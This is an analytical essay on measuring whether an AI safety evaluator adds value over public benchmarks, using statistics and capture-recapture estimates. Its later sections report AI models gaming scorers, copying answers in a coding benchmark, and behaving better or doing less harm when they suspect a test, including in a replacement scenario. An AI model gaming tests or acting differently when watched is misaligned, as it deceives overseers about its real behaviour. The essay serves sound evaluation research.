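| 56% | 108 | 438 |

The methods in the invented test disagreed on 36% of the flawed models, so the laboratory needed 69 flawed models for an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point lead. With 50 models, it had roughly a two-in-three chance. If five models share each type of flaw and the correlation between their results is 0.3, the laboratory needs about 150 models, covering 30 types of flaw. Detecting the same net lead takes a larger test when the evaluator's discoveries differ greatly from the benchmark's, even though a buyer should most want to add such an evaluator.

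Few human teams could examine enough models to include 69 flawed ones. If five in eight are flawed, as in the invented test, a team examining a dozen models per round would need nine or ten rounds. Several teams could share the work, but the result would then measure their average performance. Real models would require a larger sample, about 690 if 10% of them have a flaw.

Small tests also exaggerate the evaluator's lead when they reach significance. With 18 disagreements, a split of 13 to 5 has an exact p-value of 0.096, so 14 to 4 is the narrowest significant split. An evaluator with a true lead of 10 points over the benchmark would reach significance only in a round that happened to show a lead of 20 points or more. If evaluators publish only their significant results, the published leads will be too large. Publishing every round with its interval and pooling the rounds avoids this.

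### When people check only the reported problems

Nobody has planted the flaws in an ordinary model, and experts seldom have time to examine models that look fine. Suppose the laboratory in the example did not know which of its 80 models had flaws and investigated only those that either method flagged. It would confirm 36 flaws and reject seven false alarms. It would never examine the 37 models that both methods passed, so it would not learn that 14 of them were flawed.

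The laboratory might then report that the evaluator found 32 of 36 flaws (89%) and the benchmark 22 of 36 (61%). Both figures are far too high. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a medical example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. A screening test detects 80 of the 100. Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they find two of the 20 missed cases. The test appears to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when the true rate is 80%. It also looks bad at clearing healthy people, because doctors never checked most of those it cleared.

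The ratio of the two detection rates doesn't depend on the total number of flaws, because the total cancels and leaves 32/22 = 1.45. The evaluator finds about 45% more flaws than the benchmark, with a 95% interval from 6% to 99%. The ratio of the false alarm rates is 6/3 = 2, although with so few alarms the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.6. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, credit this use of ratios to Schatzkin and colleagues. McNemar's test doesn't need the total either, because it uses only the flaws that one method found and the other missed.

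The ratio does not show how much either method misses. Detection rates of 64% and 44% give a ratio of 1.45, but so do rates of 6.4% and 4.4%, at which both methods would miss nearly everything.

Cancer researchers have used the design at scale. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared three tests and sent women for further examination if at least one was positive. The researchers expected only 0.8% of the women to have the disease, so they planned for more than 25,500 participants to detect an improvement from 60% to 80%. They judged disease to be very unlikely after three negative tests, which allowed them to estimate the detection rates as well as their ratios. AI evaluators cannot make the same assumption about models that pass every test. In the invented test, 14 of the 37 models that both methods passed had a flaw.

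A buyer can still calculate a break-even price from partial checking if the models are a fair sample of the ones it uses. The calculation multiplies the chance of a flaw by added detection, which gives the share of models in which only the evaluator finds a real flaw. Anyone can count those models. In a sample of 1,000 real models with the example's rates, the evaluator would find 28 such flaws, and 28/1,000 × 80% × $20 million gives the same $448,000 as before. Undiscovered flaws don't affect this calculation, though they matter to a buyer who wants reassurance about a clean report.

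Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, express the trade-off as the number of extra false alarms for each extra detection. On the invented test set, the evaluator raises 3 extra false alarms for 10 extra detections, a ratio of 0.3. They warn that this ratio can change dramatically with how common the disease is. Among 1,000 real models, 100 of them flawed, replacing the benchmark with the evaluator brings 20 more detections and 90 more false alarms, a ratio of 4.5. At the costs assumed earlier, 4.5 false alarms cost $900,000 and one more detection is worth $16 million, so the switch is still worthwhile.

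The best remedy for partial checking is to examine a random sample of the models that both methods passed. If experts studied 10 of the 37 in depth and found flaws in four, the laboratory would estimate that about 15 of the 37 were flawed, close to the true 14. The evaluator's estimated detection rate would fall from 89% to 63%. With a sample of only 10, the new estimate would be rough, but it would be closer to the truth than 89%.

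Such corrections can be very large. Alonzo describes a study of a heart scan in which doctors checked the diagnosis for only 78 of 487 patients, mostly those with a positive scan. The scan appeared to detect 74% of cases of coronary artery disease, but the corrected estimate was 24%. The correction assumes that doctors chose whom to check based only on the scan. If they also picked patients who looked unwell, the corrected estimate is wrong too. Choosing the sample at random avoids this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab teaches a similar method for AI tests, which uses a small set of human judgements to correct a large set of machine judgements.

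Experts also make mistakes. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) discusses how errors in the reference standard affect a comparison, and what sample sizes are needed when doctors check only positive results. If nobody can examine the models that both methods passed, the overlap between the two sets of findings gives some evidence about what both missed. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) applies this idea to medical screening. The section "Estimating what every test missed" explains the approach.

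A laboratory can save the evaluator's time as well as the experts' by randomly assigning each model to start with either the evaluator or the benchmark. Only the models that the first method flags go on to the other method and to the experts. With 80 models like those in the example, the evaluator would examine about 53, but the result would be less precise.

In this design, comparing how many flaws each group's first method found is valid only if the groups are similar. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a trial of cervical screening in which women dropped out more often when their first test required a health worker to take the sample. Women who avoid screening are more likely to have the disease. Developers might similarly withdraw their riskiest models when the evaluator comes first.

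van de Ven and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two shares. In the example, the evaluator detects 18 of the 22 flaws that the benchmark finds (82%), and the benchmark detects 18 of the 32 that the evaluator finds (56%). Dividing 82% by 56% gives 1.45 again. This works even if one group contains more flawed models, as long as the chance that both methods detect a flaw does not depend on which goes first.

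### Evaluators that issue scores

Some evaluators give a model a risk score instead of a list of problems. To find out whether the score adds anything, a researcher can try to predict later problems with it and without it. The outcome might be whether a model has a confirmed serious incident in its first year. The researcher fits two regressions to past releases:

**log-odds of an incident = a + b × public scores**

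**log-odds of an incident = a + b × public scores + c × evaluator's score**

The coefficient c shows whether the evaluator's score is associated with incidents among models with the same public scores. But adding a variable never worsens the fit to the old data, even if the variable is pure noise. The researcher therefore has to use both equations to predict incidents in models not used in the fitting, and compare the errors. Ideally, the researcher sets aside all the models from some developers, since successive models from one company resemble one another. The evaluator should also have issued its scores before any incidents became known.

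The public scores should include measures of general ability. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* reported that results on many safety benchmarks closely track how capable a model is overall, and an evaluator's score could do the same. If more capable models have more incidents simply because more people use them for harder tasks, a score that reflected only capability would seem to predict danger.

A score can be strongly associated with problems and still be poor at detecting them. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) makes this point about medical markers. The odds ratio compares the odds of a positive result in people with a disease and in people without it. An odds ratio of 3 would attract attention in most studies, but a marker with that ratio that flags 10% of healthy people detects only 25% of people with the disease.

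In the invented test, the odds ratio is 7.1 for both the evaluator and the benchmark, although the evaluator detects 64% of the flaws and the benchmark detects 44%. By this measure, the two methods separate flawed models from clean ones equally well, and the evaluator just flags models more readily. This is consistent with the evaluator losing most of its lead when the false alarms were equal. Researchers who compare scores should therefore also report how many real problems each equation catches at the same false alarm rate.

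The main limit on this approach is lack of data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten incidents for each variable in the equation. Two public scores and the evaluator's score make three variables, which require at least 30 incidents. If 10% of models have an incident, that takes about 300 releases. Frontier developers will not release that many models for years. Firms that evaluate narrower products, such as customer service agents, may have enough cases sooner. Serious faults that the developer confirmed and fixed before release should count as incidents too.

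### Fixing the analysis in advance

In the example, the evaluator's lead is significant at one benchmark threshold but not at another, and whether it is significant also depends on whether the flaws are unrelated (it is) or come in ten types (it isn't). Someone who could choose among these analyses after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion. The evaluator and the laboratory should therefore agree on a written plan and give it to a third party before testing starts.

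The plan should first state the evaluator's intended role, because that determines the main comparison. The p-value is 0.031 for replacing the benchmark with the evaluator and 0.039 for choosing the evaluator over a second benchmark. Each result is significant on its own, but a laboratory that tests both gives the evaluator two chances to succeed.

*LLMAdBench* corrects for multiple tests with Holm's procedure, which checks the p-values from smallest to largest. With two tests, the smaller p-value must be below 0.05/2 = 0.025, and only if it passes does the analyst compare the larger with 0.05. Here the smaller is 0.031, so neither result is significant. If the plan had named replacement as the single main question, 0.031 would have been significant. With five evaluators in the same comparison, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.01. A regulator who tests many firms and publishes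 the winner without such a correction will sometimes name a firm that won by chance.

The other choices to fix in advance are the version of McNemar's test, the number of flawed and clean models, the rule for grouping similar flaws, both methods' alarm thresholds, and how to treat undecided verdicts and models that an evaluator fails to finish. Analysts can run other analyses afterwards if they label them as ideas for the next round.

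Looking at the results early also gives extra chances to find a difference by luck. Suppose that the laboratory tests for a difference after every ten flawed models and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With five looks, it would find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. An evaluator under contract has a reason to stop when the results favor it. The laboratory can keep the results sealed until the end, or plan the looks in advance and set a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate near 5%. The invented test's p-value of 0.031 would not have met that threshold.

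Pooling several rounds needs the same discipline. A laboratory that adds rounds until the total becomes significant is repeatedly testing a growing dataset. The plan should state how many rounds there will be, or how the significance threshold changes as they accumulate.

### What no findings prove

An evaluator may test a model many times and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would all be clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A clean result in 300 runs therefore makes a failure rate above about 1% implausible. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

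Even a failure rate below 1% could mean up to 100,000 failures a day if people hold ten million conversations a day with a model. The limit applies only to conversations like the ones tested. Running one prompt 300 times doesn't measure how often the model fails on other prompts. If the test instead uses ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the correlation between rewordings is 0.3, the 300 runs are equivalent to only about 81 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.7%. A judge that recognises only half of the failures doubles the limit.

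Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research laboratory, asks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a clean result, one with no failures, should change a reader's mind. Kaur compares the odds that a model fails at a given rate with the odds that it fails half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate over a 0.5% rate about 14-fold, but lowers the odds of 0.1% over 0.05% by only 23%. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

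Kaur also correctly calculates that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single failure also suggests that the rate is lower. That failure still matters, because one confirmed example proves that the model can produce a dangerous output, and no number of clean runs can disprove that.

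Kaur's more useful result for judging evaluators is that a method's failure to break a model is evidence of safety only if the method succeeds more often against dangerous models than against safe ones. In an invented case, red-teamers get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to lower the odds as much when distinguishing a harmful-output rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the red-teamers succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed campaign doesn't change those odds. Buyers therefore need to know how often an evaluator's method succeeds against each kind of model, not just how often it breaks models overall.

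In the example, one clean report from the evaluator reduces the odds of a flaw by slightly more than half. A second report from the same team would reduce them by less, since the team would tend to miss the same flaws again. A report from a different team, or from the same team with more access, might reduce them by more.

Similar caution applies to evaluators that appear to add nothing. If the evaluator had found none of the 28 flaws that the benchmark missed, its true detection rate on such flaws could still be as high as 10%. At the costs assumed here, that would be worth up to about $90,000 a model before subtracting the cost of false alarms. A buyer could reasonably refuse to pay $300,000 for the evaluation but could not conclude that it was worthless.

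## Estimating what every test missed

In the invented test, 14 of the 50 planted flaws were missed by both the evaluator and the benchmark. With ordinary models, the laboratory would know that the two methods had found 36 flaws between them, but not how many were left. It could get a rough idea from the overlap between the two sets of findings. If two separate searches find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others, whereas a small overlap suggests that many remain.

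Biologists use this reasoning, known as capture-recapture, to count animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with a pond. Someone catches 41 frogs, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62 frogs, six of which have bands. Since about a tenth of the second catch has bands, the original 41 should be about a tenth of all the frogs, so the pond holds about 424. (A correction for small samples lowers this to 377.) In general,

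**estimated total = number in first search × number in second search / number in both**

In the example, the benchmark found 22 flaws and the evaluator found 32, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 22 × 32 / 18, or about 39. Together the two tests found 36 different flaws, so the laboratory would conclude that about three remain, when there are really 14. The usual 95% interval extends only to about 44, which is below the true total of 50.

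### Why the estimate is too low

The formula assumes that the benchmark is as likely to find a flaw the evaluator missed as one the evaluator found. In the example, the benchmark found 18 of the 32 flaws the evaluator found (56%), but only 4 of the 18 the evaluator missed (22%). Flaws that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other. A simple mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce exactly these results.

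| | Flaws | Benchmark finds | Evaluator finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Hard | 36 | 8 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 50 | 22 | 32 | 18 | 14 |

The formula works within each row. It gives 18 × 8 / 4 = 36 for the hard flaws and 14 for the easy ones. It fails only for the combined list, because the easy flaws add to the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is.

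Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give a general version of this argument. Each method has some chance of missing each fault, and these chances vary from fault to fault. Then

**share both miss = (share the first misses × share the second misses) + covariance**

The covariance is positive if the same flaws are hard for both methods to find. The evaluator misses 36% of the flaws and the benchmark misses 56%, so with no covariance, about 20% of the flaws, or 10, would be missed by both. The covariance accounts for the other four flaws that both miss.

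The bias reverses if the covariance is negative, meaning that flaws that are hard for one method to find tend to be easy for the other. If the evaluator and the benchmark each found as many flaws as before but had only 10 in common, the formula would give a total of about 70, although the two methods would have found 44 of the 50 flaws and missed six.

The way people organise the searches can raise or lower the estimate. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, note that inspectors find more of the same defects when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise. An evaluator who sees the benchmark results first might spend time confirming them, which raises the overlap, or deliberately look elsewhere, which lowers it. Withholding the results until the evaluator has finished avoids both.

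False alarms also raise the estimate, because most of them appear on only one list. If the laboratory had counted the false alarms as flaws, the two lists would have contained 25 and 38 findings, with 20 in common, and the formula would have given about 48. That is close to the true total only because one error happens to offset another. The estimate rises in the same way if the laboratory counts a shared flaw as two because the reports describe it differently.

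### Lessons from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s. Briand and colleagues trace it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing. If testers find 64% of the planted defects and 16 real ones, the program should contain about 25 real defects. Later researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, in which case the program contains more than 25 real defects. The same objection applies to anyone who uses an evaluator's success with planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones it has missed.

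The method later spread to design reviews, in which several engineers separately read a design and list its faults. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, simulated reviews in which the method's assumptions fail. The standard estimate could perform poorly, but it was satisfactory if the faults were first sorted into a few groups by how hard they were to find. An AI laboratory could likewise separate flaws that appear in ordinary conversation from those that need a rare trigger.

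Geer points out that each group has to be large enough for different reviewers to find some of the same flaws. In the example, the estimate for the hard flaws is based on only four shared discoveries. Its 95% interval extends to about 49 hard flaws, or 63 flaws in all. Sorting has removed the bias, but the laboratory still can't tell whether it has found nearly all the flaws or little more than half.

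Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections. Software professionals at NASA had read eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers grouped the individual results into hypothetical teams and compared the estimated defect totals with the true ones. Most estimates were too low. For teams of three, the estimator they recommend typically fell short by 27%. No estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and an evaluator and a benchmark would count as only two.

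Correcting the estimate with past experience may help. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports that such a correction improved its results, but Briand and colleagues found limits to adjusting estimates by the errors in earlier inspections. AI evaluators have hardly any earlier cases with known totals on which to base a correction.

With several evaluators, one can use the number of flaws that turned up only once or twice. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound:

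**minimum total = flaws found + (found by exactly one)² / (2 × found by exactly two)**

Suppose two more teams examine the models in the example and bring the number of flaws found to 42. If 10 of these were each found by exactly one method and another 10 by exactly two, the minimum is 42 + 100/20 = 47. This is closer to 50 than the original estimate was, and the laboratory would know to treat it as a minimum.

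*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses this type of estimate, cautions that it covers only what the same sampling process has not yet found, not what no process could find. If every team questions the models in English, no team will find a flaw that appears only in Yoruba, and the formula can't account for it.

A buyer may care more about how often users will meet the remaining defects than about how many there are. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this by dividing the number of defects that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. If 30 defects have come up only once in 1,000 encounters, undiscovered defects should account for at most about 3% of encounters, on average. In simulations with 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%.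 The method needs a fair sample of ordinary use, which an evaluator's deliberate attacks do not provide.

### Running the same test again or a different one

Repeating a test is the easiest way to search further, but the returns diminish. A fault that the first run missed is probably hard for that method to find, so the second run will probably miss it too. Littlewood and colleagues prove that treating repeated runs as independent overstates what they will find, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

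Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which computer science students checked two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven of the students read the code and 36 ran tests. One fault in the second program was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another was missed by 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. Littlewood's team used such figures to calculate what share of the faults two people would miss.

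| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A reader paired with a tester did better than two readers or two testers on both programs. On the second program, the mixed pair also did better than expected if their results were independent, because the readers and testers had opposite weaknesses.

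Two studies from 2026 provide larger comparisons. In both, AI systems searched software for security holes, so the studies are only an analogy to evaluating AI models. A security hole has a definite location, and testers can often confirm it by exploiting it, whereas a model's misbehaviour may be a matter of degree.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 configurations, each combining a language model with software to operate it, by running each one twice on the code of a working product. The product's vulnerabilities were not public, so the models could not have memorised reports of them. Together the configurations found 265 confirmed security root causes. The best configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) over its two runs. Of the 265, 38 were found by only one model. On average, a single run found between 68% and 91%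 of what the same model found in two.

These figures show that the configurations found different things, but not how much more, if anything, using several configurations finds than repeating one. The total of 265 comes from 48 runs and the 160 from only two, so GLM-5.3 might have closed some of the gap with more runs.

We can use the repeated runs to check capture-recapture on real data. The last column below shows the basic formula's estimates for four of the models.

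| Model | First run | Second run | In both runs | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 120 | 128 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 109 | 121 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

The estimates for all 24 configurations are far below the 265 known root causes, and GLM-5.3's is the highest. Gemma-4-31B's estimate is the most misleading because its results are the most consistent. Its second run found everything the first did and only four more root causes, so the formula implies that nothing is left to find, although the other models found at least 242 that it missed. An evaluator that reports the same few problems every time can seem thorough for the same reason.

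Even 265 is a minimum. Further experiments and reviews of discarded reports confirmed another 65 defects, including ordinary bugs, that were absent from the main results of all 48 runs. The study covers only one codebase. Because different models ran on different software, it cannot fully separate the effects of the models from those of the software.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compares running several models once each with running one model repeatedly, using the same total number of runs. Ten inexpensive models each made four passes through eight open-source projects, looking for 95 known vulnerabilities. On average, one pass found 68% of what four passes found. Four passes of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass from each of the four leading models found an expected 68.

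An advantage of three vulnerabilities is small, and Simecek and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. But the other three models were weaker than GPT-5.6 luna, so variety more than made up for their lower individual performance. Variety could also save money, since twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

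Repeated scanning accounted for much more of the improvement than using different models. Each model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four passes than in one. A buyer who replaced one scan with scans from four different models might therefore attribute the gain to the variety of models, when it came mostly from scanning four times.

All ten models used the same scanning software, which may have made their results more alike. When they were also given a generated briefing on the code, all ten missed the same 11 vulnerabilities in all four passes, nine of them in C projects. The researchers work for or with AISLE, a company that develops such scanners. AISLE's AI originally discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, so the benchmark leaves out any it missed. The scanners were also told which files to examine, and nobody has audited the automated judge that scored them.

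### Choosing the next evaluation

Running the same prompts repeatedly can also expose hidden failures in AI models. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few runs to predict which prompts are most likely to hide failures, then running those prompts more often. A buyer should find out what additional failures this would reveal before paying for a different evaluator.

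Suppose the laboratory in the example repeats the benchmark and detects 5 of the 28 flaws that the first run missed, including 3 that the evaluator also found. The evaluator's contribution then falls from 14 flaws to 11. At the costs assumed earlier, the expected gain from hiring it falls from $448,000 to $352,000, before subtracting the cost of false alarms. The $96,000 difference is the value of the 3 flaws that the buyer could have found by running the benchmark again.

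The same reasoning applies to a second evaluator. After the benchmark and the first evaluator, 14 flaws remain. Suppose the buyer can hire either the same team again or a different team with a lower detection rate.

| | Flaws it detects (of 50) | New flaws (of the 14 left) | Expected gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team again | 32 | 2 | $64,000 |
| Different team | 25 | 5 | $160,000 |

The different team is worth more than twice as much even though it finds fewer flaws overall, so a buyer who compared only detection rates would choose the wrong team.

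Littlewood and colleagues show that if two rounds of one method would be as effective as two rounds of another, one round of each is more effective still. But if one method is much weaker, repeating the stronger one may find more flaws. A buyer needs to know which flaws each evaluator misses, so whoever runs a test with planted flaws should publish the overall detection rates and, once the test set is retired, the results for each flaw.

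Until such results exist, a buyer can ask how a new evaluator's access, languages, tools and staff differ from those of the evaluators it has already used. Two firms that run the same auditing tool with the same language model may miss many of the same flaws, so hiring the second could reveal little that the first didn't.

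## How gamed benchmarks distort the comparison

A public benchmark can become worse at detecting problems even if its items never change. Developers may train on those items, adjust a model to the benchmark's style or publish only their best result. The score then improves while the problem remains. An evaluator with new tests will look good compared with such a benchmark, even if its staff have no particular skill.

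Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter, classifies these practices by mechanism because each mechanism needs a different defence. It also notes that a developer usually wants a high score but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous capabilities, because regulators worry less about a model that seems weak.

### Contamination and tuning

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on much of the internet, where people post and discuss public benchmarks. A contaminated model may give the approved answer to a benchmark item and still misbehave when a user makes the same request in different words.

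Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, contains a likely case of this distortion. On MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, Muse Spark scored 15.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 18.6, far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.0. Meta's staff inspected the transcripts and found that the two leading models seemed to recall winning solutions to some of the competitions. Meta competes with both models' developers, and it does not estimate how much recall raised the two models' scores, so the true gap could be large or small.

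Earlier audits suggest exposure to test items is common. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and searchable text. In another test, GPT-4 inferred 57% of the answers researchers had masked in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But these results don't measure how much exposure raised scores. Comparing scores on old and new items gives a better idea. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a small 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

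A developer can also raise a score by training on material that merely resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

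Some of that gain may be useful to people who ask the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask, but treating it all as a general improvement would be misleading. Similarly, a developer can train a model to refuse requests phrased like those in a safety benchmark and leave its response to other phrasings largely unchanged.

### Submitting many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of head-to-head comparisons between the two.

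Part of such a gain is real, because one version may be better than the others, and part is luck. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the leaderboard's rules. They recommend permanently publishing every result and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

Luck could hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose a benchmark flags any model that fails more than 20% of the 50 items in one category, and a model's true failure rate there is 25%. A single run will miss the flaw about 26% of the time. If a developer tests five equally flawed versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 78%. With ten versions, it is 95%.

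### Exploiting the scorer

Some benchmarks can award points for work that a model has not done. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, published in April 2026, describes an AI agent that searched the scoring code of 13 popular benchmarks for such weaknesses. The agent produced 45 working demonstrations of inflated scores, some of them perfect. Some benchmarks left the answers where the tested model could access them, and others never checked that the model had completed the task.

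The demonstrations prove that people could inflate these scores, not that any developer did. But models sometimes exploit scorers without being told to. According to *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, METR found such behaviour in more than 30% of its evaluation runs with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Cheating can raise a benchmark score by less than its frequency suggests. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but researchers found that it had copied the answer from the project's history in 24.4% of its runs. The corrected score was 76.2%, 5.2 points lower, presumably because the model could solve many of those tasks without copying. A buyer should therefore ask for a corrected score as well as a count of suspicious runs.

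### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To look for this evaluation awareness, Meta had a language model search Muse Spark's written reasoning for any suspicion that it was being tested. The summary of Meta's report puts the rate of such suspicion at 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal tests, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The second pair is probably safer to use, because the results listed for the six public tests average 17.6%.

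Publicity may not explain the whole gap. Two versions of DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will deceive people, each produced suspicion in about 36% of samples, while the other four public tests averaged less than 9%. Meta's internal tests covered less dramatic subjects, such as flattery and unclear requests. Meta suggests that the model may have learned about the public tests in training, or the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic.

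A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts its score only if it changes what the model does. In 3 of 20 evaluations, Meta found that the model did better, by a statistically significant margin, when its reasoning mentioned a test. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that a model should decline to answer, the model correctly declined in 82% of the samples where its reasoning mentioned a test and 57% of the others. But its reasoning mentioned a test in just 8.5% of samples, so even if suspicion caused the entire difference, it raised the overall score by only about two points.

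The effect may have been larger in the next version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports an average suspicion rate of 27.9% across four tests, from 0.8% on an internal test of flattery to 75% on Agentic Misalignment, a public test in which an AI agent at a fictional company can avoid replacement or protect its goals only by doing harm. On Agentic Misalignment, Muse Spark 1.1 took a harmful action in 0.3% of the samples where it expressed suspicion and in 4.1% of the rest. If suspicion caused the difference, the model would do harm nearly four times as often when it did not suspect a test as its overall rate of 1.1% suggests.

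According to both reports, something else about the samples could explain such differences. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make Meta's rates too low. An evaluator that relies on staged scenarios has the same problem.

### Adding a refreshed benchmark

If a model has memorised a public benchmark's answers, almost any competent test with unseen items will find flaws that the benchmark misses. An evaluator could find several by rewriting the benchmark's prompts and running them once. Those flaws would be real, and a buyer might be glad to know about them, but anyone able to write similar prompts could have found them.

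To separate this advantage from the evaluator's skill, the laboratory can add a third arm to the experiment, a refreshed benchmark made of new items that follow the public benchmark's specification. Suppose that the original model behind the 80 test models had memorised good answers to many of the public items, and that the test models kept these answers after the laboratory planted the flaws. The results might then look like this.

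| Method | Flaws detected (of 50) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 22 (44%) | |
| Refreshed benchmark | 28 (56%) | 6 flaws, from new items |
| Evaluator | 32 (64%) | 4 flaws, from the evaluator's method |

Six of the evaluator's ten extra detections therefore come from its fresh test items and four from its method. This assumes the refreshed benchmark flags three of the 30 clean models, as the public one does.

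A lead of four flaws is too small to establish that the evaluator's method is better. Suppose the refreshed benchmark still detects the original 22 flaws and six more, five of which the evaluator also found. The evaluator then detects nine flaws that the benchmark misses, and the benchmark detects five that the evaluator misses. The exact p-value is 0.42, and the 95% interval for the evaluator's lead runs from about −6 to 22 percentage points.

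Hiring the evaluator would uncover 14 more flaws for a buyer who had only the public benchmark, but nine more for a buyer who already had the refreshed one. At the costs assumed earlier, the expected gain falls from $448,000 to $288,000 per model, before subtracting the cost of false alarms. The new items would save the $160,000 difference for a buyer who could get them elsewhere. A regulator might do better to pay for the items once and use them on many models.

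### Writing the new items

New items can be harder than the old ones by accident, so a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination. The laboratory can check by running both sets on models trained before the benchmark was published. If those models fail 10% of the old items and 12% of the new ones, while recent models fail 10% and 20%, the new items' extra difficulty explains about two points of the recent models' ten-point gap. The other eight points suggest that the recent models had an advantage on the old items.

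Test writers should not choose questions because particular models fail them. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for this, because its organisers kept questions that five selected models had got wrong. Such a filter can make two equally able models look very different. Suppose each model can solve half of all possible questions, but the test includes only questions that the first solves and the second doesn't. The first would score 100% and the second zero.

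People independent of the evaluator should write the items for the refreshed benchmark, since the evaluator could make it easy to beat. These writers need the public specification, the same number of items in each category and the same rule for setting the alarm threshold. They should not know which flaws the laboratory has planted.

Even well-written new items remove only some of the distortions.

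| Distortion | Do new items remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Yes, until the new items leak | Regular replacement |
| Tuning to the test | Partly, since they resemble the old ones | Requests in varied styles and settings |
| Submitting many versions | Yes, if someone else runs the released model | Publication of every attempt |
| Exploitable scorer | No, if the scorer stays the same | An audit of the scorer and transcripts |
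| Evaluation awareness | Only if the model recognises particular items | Scenarios based on real use |

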